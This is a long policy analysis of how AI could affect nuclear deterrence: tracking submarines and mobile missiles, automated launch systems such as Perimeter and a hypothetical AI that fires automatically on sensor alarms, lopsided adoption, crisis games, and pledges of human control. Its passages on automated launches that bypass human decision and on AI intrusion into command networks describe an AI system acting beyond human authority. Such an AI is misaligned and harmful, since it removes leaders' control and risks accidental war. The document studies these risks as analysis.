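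Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think finding submarines is much harder than it sounds. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Only low-frequency sounds travel far, and the ocean distorts them. Shipping is making the sea noisier while submarines become quieter. Submarines are already so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater.

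A magnetometer with a range of 6 kilometres covers about 113 square kilometres. To cover 20 million square miles, or 52 million square kilometres, a navy would need about 460,000 of them, even if their coverage never overlapped. If each had a range of 60 kilometres, it would need about 4,600. But a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor with ten times the range must be 1,000 times as sensitive. Software can extract more from a weak signal, but it cannot recover one that is lost in the noise.

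Drones could search more selectively, but Horowitz doubts that they would make the ocean transparent. They would have to be quiet and stay out for long periods, and their small size limits their power supply and sensors. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but monitoring even these boats would take so many sensors that a navy would first need better batteries and smaller electronics. AI might help engineers invent these, as Pimpale expects, but somebody would still have to manufacture and deploy them.

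Pimpale suggests that an attacker using lasers could wait for good weather. Suppose each of nine American boats has a 60 per cent chance of being under a clear sky on a given day. If the weather over each boat is independent, all nine will be under clear skies on about 1 day in 100. An attacker could wait three months for such a day, so cloud alone is not much protection. All nine boats would also have to be shallow enough for the lasers to reach, and none could be under sea ice, which the lasers cannot penetrate.

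### From finding a submarine to destroying it

Drones cannot easily send messages from under water, and a missile takes time to arrive, so the submarine may have moved away from the reported position by then. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge could destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles, an area of about 41 square kilometres. After an hour at 5 knots, a submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres, so the attacker would need at least seven such weapons. Because this area grows with the square of the delay, the attacker would need about 60 after three hours.

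For a country with thousands of warheads, an hour's delay is a serious but manageable problem. It matters more to China, which has about 620 warheads in all, according to Kristensen and Korda. An attack submarine or armed drone that stayed close behind its target could avoid the delay, but its crew or software would still have to receive the order to attack at the same moment as all the other attackers.

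The attacker might also fail to find a submarine. Pimpale argues that imperfect tracking could be enough if missile defences stopped whatever that submarine fired. The United States has 44 interceptors that each have about a 55 per cent chance of success, so on average they would stop about 24 warheads, but a submarine loaded like an American one would fire about 80. The plan therefore needs a vast new missile defence as well as a new surveillance system, and it would have to work the first time because nobody could rehearse it. For the missile defence, Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space.

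Winter-Levy notes that the other side can respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can also use their own sensor networks to guard the waters where their submarines patrol. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's conclusion that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about steady progress, but argues that a country with far better AI could move faster than its rival could respond.

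The outcome therefore depends mainly on how quickly the two sides can adapt. Pimpale thinks a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with advanced AI, compared with a year or two for new satellites. But a navy can change its patrol routes, send its boats deeper and deploy decoys without building a new submarine. For the American fleet, which is large and disperses across deep oceans, the sceptics have the stronger case. Pimpale's argument is more worrying for a country with one or two boats at sea, especially noisy ones in shallow water. Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress in AI could change the assessment.

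### Missiles on the road

Mobile missiles are easier to find than submarines. Russia and China carry some of their intercontinental missiles on large trucks, which satellites can photograph. Winter-Levy considers searching these images a natural task for AI, because governments already collect more of them than analysts can examine. China displays its launchers in parades, which gives developers pictures for training their software. Even if the software only narrows the area where a truck might be, an attacker can cover that area with fewer warheads.

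Pimpale believes it is already possible to build enough radar satellites to follow trucks continuously across a whole country, and reports that the United States plans to begin launching a new tracking system in 2028. In peacetime the trucks are mostly in their garrisons, so a surprise attacker would not need to track them.

Once the trucks have dispersed, cheap countermeasures work surprisingly well. Crews can move at night, hide under bridges, send out decoy trucks and drive faster. If a warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive, doubling a truck's speed doubles the distance it can cover in that time and can quadruple the area the attacker has to hit. Pimpale agrees that a government could cover its patrol roads with radar-blocking metal mesh within months, but warns that each such measure makes the force more expensive and more like a fixed one. Mobile missiles look less secure than submarines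 against AI, and the danger is greatest before their owner has built the covers and decoys.

### How much tracking would be enough?

An attacker needs to be almost certain of finding every nuclear weapon. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's list of where all of China's are. A sensible president would want to test the system, but could not test it against the whole force at once.

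A defender might become frightened much sooner. In the earlier example, *W* was 5 for a country with resilient forces and 40 for one with vulnerable forces. If a leader now thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival can track all the country's submarines, the expected *W* is 8.5 and the launch threshold falls only slightly, from 95 to 92 per cent. If the leader becomes convinced that the rival can track them all, the threshold falls to 71 per cent, even if the belief is false and the rival would never dare to attack.

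Early progress in tracking is therefore unlikely to cause panic by itself. The danger is that a defender will conclude that its submarines are exposed long before the attacker is confident of tracking them. The defender might then adopt launch on warning in response to a capability the attacker does not have. Secrecy makes this more likely, since neither navy will reveal how many submarines it can follow.

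### Perimeter, a machine for waiting

The Soviet system Perimeter was also meant to let leaders wait. If headquarters fell silent after an attack, it would have passed launch authority to a duty officer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop* that it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and that the officer sat in a protected bunker. According to Horowitz, most accounts describe rockets that would have flown over the country and transmitted the launch order to the surviving forces. Specialists still disagree about exactly how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

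Perimeter has a similar purpose to a missile submarine. It also waited for explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than a radar track. But the Soviet Union kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but do little to deter American ones. AI that protected communications might have the same limitation.

A network that repairs itself keeps leaders in contact with their forces, so they can still order a ceasefire or decide not to retaliate. Perimeter, by contrast, was meant for when leaders could do neither. An accidental nuclear explosion together with a communications failure might have met its conditions, and the officer in the bunker would then have had to decide whether to launch.

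Horowitz suggests that a country with few nuclear weapons might value uncrewed submarines that could stay at sea for years. Russia has described such a weapon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, though analysts dispute how close it is to service. It might survive a first strike very well, but nobody would be aboard to recognise a mistake in a crisis.

### Automated threats

Automation can also make a threat more frightening by removing the chance to reconsider. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces, but he did not mention nuclear weapons.

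Participants then read a second version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line. In one variant he kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons and said whether Britain should cross the line anyway.

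The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, each of whom saw one of the two nuclear threats. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament. Because there were so few, each saw both threats, in random order.

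| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| More believable | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| More willing to back down | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Greater fear of accidental launch | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

Making the threat explicit had clearer effects than automating it. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague threat, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and favour higher military spending, so they had a drawback for the country making them.

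Members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not Russia had automated the launch, yet they were more willing to back down when it had. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have found it easier to justify retreating from a machine. The study did not test either explanation. The nine-point difference in willingness to back down amounts to only about ten of the 117 members.

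In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and effective, but they also call the effects modest and the results somewhat inconsistent. The more cautious description fits the evidence better. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, and might fail.

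A missile submarine lets its government wait for better evidence of an attack, but Putin's imaginary automatic system would fire at the first sign of one. If its sensors raised a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days, like the single warning system in the earlier example, and Russia left it on for a month, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch would be about 0.3 per cent. Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance works in the same way, but here a sensor fault would be enough to carry out the threat.

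The experiments matter for protective AI because, to a rival, a program that reroutes launch orders could look much like one that issues them. Shanahan warns that merely appearing to reduce human oversight of nuclear forces could be destabilising. A government that uses AI to protect its communications therefore has reason to explain which decisions people still make, even though its rivals cannot fully verify what it says.

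Schwartz and Horowitz think the surest way for a nuclear-armed state to avoid being trapped by automated threats is to strengthen its own second-strike forces. That would also make it less tempted to build a system like Perimeter.

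## What happens when one side adopts AI first

Nuclear rivals are unlikely to adopt working AI at the same time. In asymmetric adoption, one side has working AI in its nuclear or related forces while the other has none or lags well behind. This may make it easier for the leading side to wait in a crisis and harder for the other side.

### Two rivals and two thresholds

Suppose a country has fragile communications, and its *W*, the loss from waiting if an attack is real, is 40. It would launch on warning once it was 71 per cent sure of an attack. Its rival has resilient forces and a *W* of 5, so its threshold is 95 per cent. The first country then installs AI that reroutes its orders and finds flaws in its command software. Its *W* falls to 5 and its threshold rises to 95 per cent.

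The rival cannot see what the new software does, and similar tools might find flaws in the rival's command network or help locate its missiles. If the rival concludes that the adopter is preparing a counterforce strike, its *W* rises from 5 to 40 and its threshold drops from 95 to 71 per cent. A false alarm that left either leader 80 per cent sure of an attack would then cause the rival to launch and the adopter to wait, the reverse of what would have happened before the adoption.

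The two countries' combined gain or loss in safety depends on how worried the rival becomes. Suppose each leader faces one serious false alarm, independent of the other's, and each leader's confidence that an attack is under way is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent. The resulting chances are far too high to be realistic, but they allow a comparison.

| Situation | Adopter launches by mistake | Rival launches by mistake | At least one does |
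|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 57% | 10% | 61% |
| After, rival not worried | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| After, rival thinks a first-strike purpose is as likely as not | 10% | 37% | 43% |
| After, rival convinced of it | 10% | 57% | 61% |

In this example, adoption makes the pair safer unless the rival is completely convinced that the tools serve a first strike. But the example assumes that the adopter started out vulnerable. If both countries had begun with a *W* of 5, the adopter would have gained nothing, and a convinced rival would have raised the chance of at least one mistaken launch from 18 to 61 per cent. This is a problem for the case for AI, because the United States is likely to adopt it first and already keeps eight to ten missile submarines at sea. It could still gain from better communications, but less than a country with exposed forces would.

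A frightened rival is also more dangerous to the adopter. In the earlier crisis example, the chance of an attack started at 1 per cent and rose to 50 per cent when one sensor raised an alarm and a second stayed silent. If the rival's lower threshold increases the starting chance to 3 per cent, the same evidence raises it to 75 per cent. A leader with a launch threshold of 95 per cent would still wait, but one with a threshold of 71 per cent would launch. The rival's fear is therefore most dangerous when both sides have fragile forces.

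### How the slower side might respond

*How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi's policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, identifies four ways military AI could undermine deterrence. AI could expose retaliatory forces, weaken command systems by breaking their encryption or faking an attack, and shorten the time for decisions. The fourth, which is directly relevant when one side adopts AI first, is that an inflated belief in one side's advantage could lead to riskier escalation plans meant to keep forces from being neutralised, even if the advantage is not real.

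A country that already has warning sensors could adopt launch on warning quickly, since it would need new orders and procedures more than new weapons. It could also delegate launch authority to commanders in the field. Delegation would lower *W* but increase the number of people who could make a mistake. If ten commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly firing in a crisis, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be about 1 in 100.

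Building more weapons is expensive and takes longer. In the earlier example of 50 mobile launchers, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one still left a 92 per cent chance that at least one survived. If AI raised the attacker's success rate to 99 per cent, the defender would need about 255 launchers to restore that 92 per cent chance. China is expanding its arsenal, which Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect to grow from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. But this is poor evidence that China is responding to AI, because American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons also give it reasons to want more warheads.

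The lagging side might instead rush its own AI into service. It is under the most pressure to hurry, but it is also the least able to tolerate the resulting errors. Suppose a hastily tested warning system raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. During a crisis with a 1 per cent starting chance of attack, an alarm from the worse system is about 91 per cent likely to be real. A secure country would wait for more evidence, but a country with a threshold of 71 per cent would launch, and it would face false alarms ten times as often.

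A lead in conventional forces could provoke similar reactions. Horowitz suggests that governments may fear losing an AI-driven conventional war so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned nuclear decision, which would make launch on warning and delegated authority more attractive. But he adds that nuclear plans usually cover wars that are going badly, so governments already prepare for short deadlines. This counterargument is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share radars or satellites that an enemy might attack for purely conventional reasons.

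### When a lead does no harm

A country that gets better than its rival at dismissing false alarms or rerouting messages does not threaten that rival, unless it relies on its improved warning to adopt a launch-on-warning policy.

A lead is also less dangerous if the rival's retaliatory forces do not depend on anything AI might threaten. Quiet submarines in the deep ocean, with commanders who can receive orders by several routes, would keep *W* low even if the other side had much better software. A country whose few missiles sit at known bases lacks this protection.

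A disarming strike requires physical equipment as well as software, and satellites can see much of that equipment being built. A country that sees its rival's AI improve without matching growth in the rival's tracking satellites, submarine-hunting forces or missile defences has some reason to stay calm. Cyber attack is the exception, because a country can prepare it without building anything visible.

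If the weaker side adopts AI first, the outcome could be even better. Reliable communication links would ease its fear of losing control of its missiles without giving its stronger rival much reason to worry. This depends on the software working, and a weak state may have less money and data to test it with.

The length of the lead has mixed effects. A rival that expects to catch up in a year may wait. But if it thinks the leader will soon be able to disarm it, it has a reason to act while its forces can still retaliate. The leader may also be tempted to press its demands before its advantage disappears.

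### What the public knows about adoption

Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command. There is much less public evidence that particular systems are in service. A year earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, although he and Kimball may differ on what counts as part of the system.

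Most of the visible work is American. It includes software to reduce false missile tracks, the Defense Innovation Unit's request for sensor-fusion prototypes, and continuing work on the cyber security of command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* also lists the protection of nuclear facilities, conflict modelling and military logistics as American uses of neural networks, but a Russian news site is weak evidence of American practice. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme that sought to use machine learning to outperform people at tracking tasks at sea. A Russian or Chinese planner could easily see that programme as part of the same effort as improvements to early warning.

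The United States has also turned down some automation. In 2016, while the Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles said he planned for the B-21 to have a crew and liked having a person aboard a nuclear-armed aircraft.

Russia inherited Perimeter and has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. According to Horowitz, Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. These examples suggest an interest in automation but reveal little about machine learning in Russian warning or communications.

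*AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) reports that experts in China debate how AI could improve precision guidance, missile targeting and awareness of a developing attack. China's official AI plan of July 2025 does not mention military uses. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) saw signs in early 2026 that both China and the United States were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

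Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made public statements about human control of nuclear weapons, but those statements do not identify any AI system in their forces. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

The public record cannot show who is ahead. The United States publishes more budgets, contracts and testimony than Russia or China, so its lead may look larger than it is. A rival's intelligence services know more than the public, but they also have to guess how well secret software works.

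Mennesson and Harjani ask whether American and Chinese silence about AI in nuclear command comes from inattention or a deliberate wish to keep an advantage. They argue that both governments put competition ahead of stability and so leave a dangerous gap in oversight. Their evidence is mainly what official policies leave out, so it cannot show whether the silence is due to neglect or secrecy. The difference may not matter much to a worried rival, which has to plan for what the other side might be hiding.

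### Why insecure states may take the greatest risks

Horowitz mainly argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability will shape how it uses AI. A state that trusts its forces to survive has little reason to accept an unreliable system in return for more speed or endurance, but one that fears a first strike would leave it helpless may think the trade worthwhile. He thinks confidence in the American second-strike capability may be one reason senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system.

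He contrasts this with Russia, which sees its conventional forces as inferior to those of the United States and may therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This could explain its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, as vulnerable nuclear powers, might also be tempted by such systems. *Nukes and AI*, ChinaTalk's interview with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, also discusses why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

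The type of government may also matter. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their own officers. Automation could reduce the number of people able to disobey a launch order and so give the leader more control. But leaders of every kind want to decide for themselves whether to escalate, and a machine that fires without their approval takes that choice away.

These two explanations are hard to separate. Russia and North Korea are autocracies that also feel threatened, so risky automation in either country would fit both. Britain would be a more useful test because it is a democracy that depends on four submarines, often with only one at sea. If Britain became less sure that its submarine at sea could stay hidden and then began to automate its nuclear decisions, that would support Horowitz's argument about second-strike confidence. If it remained cautious, its type of government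 or its alliance with the United States might be the better explanation.

If Horowitz is right, the most dangerous consequence of an American lead might be that Russia or North Korea builds a badly tested system in response, even if the American software worked perfectly. He also expects the danger to peak when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy AI but engineers have not yet fixed its main faults. Very slow progress would discourage deployment, and very fast progress might make the systems reliable sooner.

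### A crisis game with an unknown rival

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two crisis exercises that CSIS ran in early 2023 to test how officials would respond to a rival's AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State.

The researchers scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis worsened over three rounds. They randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same information about the dispute and the military balance. One group also knew what kind of AI Purple had and that it matched Green's. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

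In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The overall level of pressure did not differ significantly between players who knew about Purple's AI and those who did not, but the pattern of choices did. Players who knew chose the mildest options 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group. Players who did not know chose options at the third of six severity levels 23 times, compared with 14, apparently to probe what Purple could do.

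Purple then fired cruise missiles at Green's ally, and the players chose which part of Purple's military network to attack. The informed group favoured attacking the systems that supported Purple's decisions, hoping to slow the crisis, while the uninformed group favoured attacking the weapons themselves. Some players worried that if they cut Purple's communications, its algorithms would produce worse recommendations from old data.

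In the last round, Purple used conventional weapons against Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases. The uninformed group now chose significantly stronger conventional retaliation, but both groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

CSIS concludes that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The design does not support this, because the experiment varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how much AI Purple had. CSIS proposes further games in which the rival has no AI or has more of it, which would come closer to asymmetric adoption.

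The sample was also too small to rule out large effects. If the groups were about equal in size, the share of players making a given choice would have had to change by about as much as a rise from 25 to 75 per cent for the experiment to detect it reliably. The one significant result could be luck, because CSIS made at least six comparisons. If these were independent and used the usual 5 per cent standard, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in four. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so a few persuasive people could have influenced the others in their group.

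Most importantly, both states in the game had a second-strike capability, which excludes the rival whose *W* has risen to 40, the case in which a lead in AI should be most dangerous. Shanahan adds that no current simulation can reproduce the complexity of the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. The CSIS games are still useful as a source of the hypothesis that officials use more force when they know little about a rival's AI, and as a reason to test whether disclosure would help.

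### Sharing warning data

A country with better early warning could share some of its data with its rival. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange data on missile launches. Russian officers had already worked beside Americans in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year 2000, in case the change of date disrupted military computers. But the Moscow centre never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

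Shared warning data is most useful when a third party has launched the rocket. If a joint warning centre had existed in 1995, American officers there could have told their Russian colleagues that the rocket off Norway was not an American missile, and shown them its track. Shared data is much less convincing when one partner suspects the other of attacking, because an attacker would try to send reassuring data.

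Suppose a leader is 80 per cent sure of an attack, but data from the suspected attacker shows no launch. If an attacker could fake this data 90 per cent of the time, the leader should still be about 78 per cent sure. If technical safeguards cut that to 10 per cent, the leader's estimate would fall to about 29 per cent. The safeguards therefore matter more than the speed or quality of the software that analyses the data.

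Countries can also help their partners build early-warning systems, as Putin said in 2019 that Russia was doing for China. Better sensors might help China dismiss false alarms, which would benefit the United States as well. But they might also make it practical for China to launch on warning for the first time. If the Russian and Chinese systems shared software, one fault could cause false alarms in both countries.

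Horowitz raises the possibility of sharing technology that makes a rival's AI safer without making it more capable. He compares this to the electronic locks on warheads. One candidate might be a library of recorded false alarms, which a rival could use to train software to recognise reflections and falling debris. But the recordings could also reveal what the owner's satellites can detect. Horowitz concedes that nobody has worked out how such sharing would operate.

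### Promises of human control

Governments have found it easier to promise that people will control nuclear weapons. These promises differ considerably in scope, as shown by the Arms Control Association's collection of statements and by reports of the November 2026 meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

| Who | When | What people should control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | August 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
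| United States, China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China | November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| United States | May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field |
| United States, China | November 2026 | Major military actions, according to an American official |

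Pakistan has also endorsed the principle and urged other nuclear-armed states to do so. The word "informing" in the American texts matters because early warning informs a president's decision. The 2024 statement by President Joe Biden and Xi covers only the final choice.

Even the broader wording allows a great deal of automation. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the president. A human would still make the decision, but using only information the machine supplied. War on the Rocks argues that errors can spread unnoticed through complex systems whether or not people remain in the process. SIPRI (2025) therefore recommends that governments discuss how much human control each task requires and set clear limits.

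They would first have to agree on terms. Russia opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to write a shared definition, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. CNAS (2025) also recommends technical criteria for when and how people should take part in nuclear-related processes.

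The latest American and Chinese promise on military AI is vague. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at Shenzhen that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

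At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The declaration's text, printed in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), does not mention AI.

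In October 2025, Mennesson and Harjani thought further steps beyond the Biden–Xi statement were unlikely in the short term. They were too pessimistic about promises, since the Shenzhen agreement came 13 months later. Their doubt that the two countries would agree to limit AI inside nuclear command systems has held up better, because the Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, contains no such limit.

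American law also lacks a detailed rule. In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy covers how a decision is carried out but does not address how software may shape the decision itself. In 2023, members of both parties introduced a separate bill to write the Pentagon's human-in-the-loop policy into law.

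According to Pravda.Ru, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 in December 2025, calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. The reported objection was that its vague language could restrict military development. The same article describes closed talks on AI among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and France also mentioned human control in their national reports for the treaty's 2026 review conference.

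All these promises address the fear that a machine might start a war by itself. They do little to reassure a rival whose *W* has risen from 5 to 40, because a president who personally ordered a counterforce strike would not break them.

### Leaving command systems alone

Promises not to attack NC3 would address that fear more directly. Sethi proposes a ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command systems and crisis communication channels. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution propose narrower limits. Sisson would allow only people to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command system. Jiang would forbid AI to attack such a system on its own and would add a military hotline for AI incidents. The Straits Times reports that neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

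The narrower limits would help with accidents. If an American program broke into a Chinese command network without orders, Washington could use the hotline to admit it, and an existing ban on such attacks would make the explanation more believable. But the limits would still allow attacks ordered by humans, so they would do little to reassure a rival that feared a first strike. Sethi's ban would do more to address that fear.

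Any ban has to address spying, because if it allowed spying, a victim that found foreign code could not tell whether its rival had broken the promise. A ban on every intrusion would be clearer, but governments would be reluctant to give up spying that could show whether an enemy is preparing to launch. A government could at least tell its intelligence services to stay out of the systems that carry launch orders, where finding an intruder would be most alarming.

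Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union made during the Cold War. Under that agreement, the two countries notified each other and exchanged information to prevent misunderstandings between ships, and Horowitz thinks it slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. A new version could cover drones and other systems that use machine learning. If one of them strayed, its owner would have an agreed way to report an accident.

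Such an agreement would work best in peacetime, as Horowitz says, because outsiders cannot see how much of a system's behaviour is autonomous. In a crisis, a government might falsely call a deliberate probe an accident. Regular reports in peacetime could make a true explanation somewhat more credible, since the other side would know how often such systems fail.

### Limits that nobody can check

Lin doubts that rivals will agree to any limits on AI in nuclear systems, because they could not verify compliance. Satellites could count missile silos and watch submarines under construction, but they could not see AI development, which happens indoors. Inspectors would have to examine the code running on a command centre's computers, and a determined government could disguise what the code was for. Lin concludes that states should not rely on agreements to give up AI that threatens each other's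 forces.

The objection is strongest where a country could gain a lot by cheating. For example, a country that secretly kept software for finding an enemy's submarines might gain a decisive advantage, so its rival could not trust a promise alone. The objection is weaker for a promise to keep a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons, because most leaders want that control anyway, and a government that secretly handed the decision to a machine would run much of the risk itself. But Horowitz warns that states afraid of losing their leaders in a first strike may refuse even this promise, because an automatic trigger could seem worth the danger to them.

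Confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, can also help without full verification. They are less formal than arms control, and a government can stop using them if it suspects deception. But Horowitz notes that disclosure could reveal a system's capabilities or help a rival improve its own AI, which may make the United States especially cautious with China.

Some safeguards involve hardware that inspectors could examine more easily than code. Pravda.Ru mentions proposals for one-way data links between intelligence systems and command centres, physical isolation of launch systems, and mechanical locks that need two keys. Sethi similarly recommends keeping launch commands physically separate from early-warning systems. An inspector might confirm that a particular cable carried data in only one direction, but ruling out other cables in the building would require a close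 search that few governments would allow a rival to make.

Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. A country can do some of this alone, for instance by removing its silo missiles. CNAS recommends investing in AI-enabled cyber and space systems to make them more resilient and less attractive to attack. Such unilateral measures help the slower side because they lower *W* whether or not its rival can be trusted.
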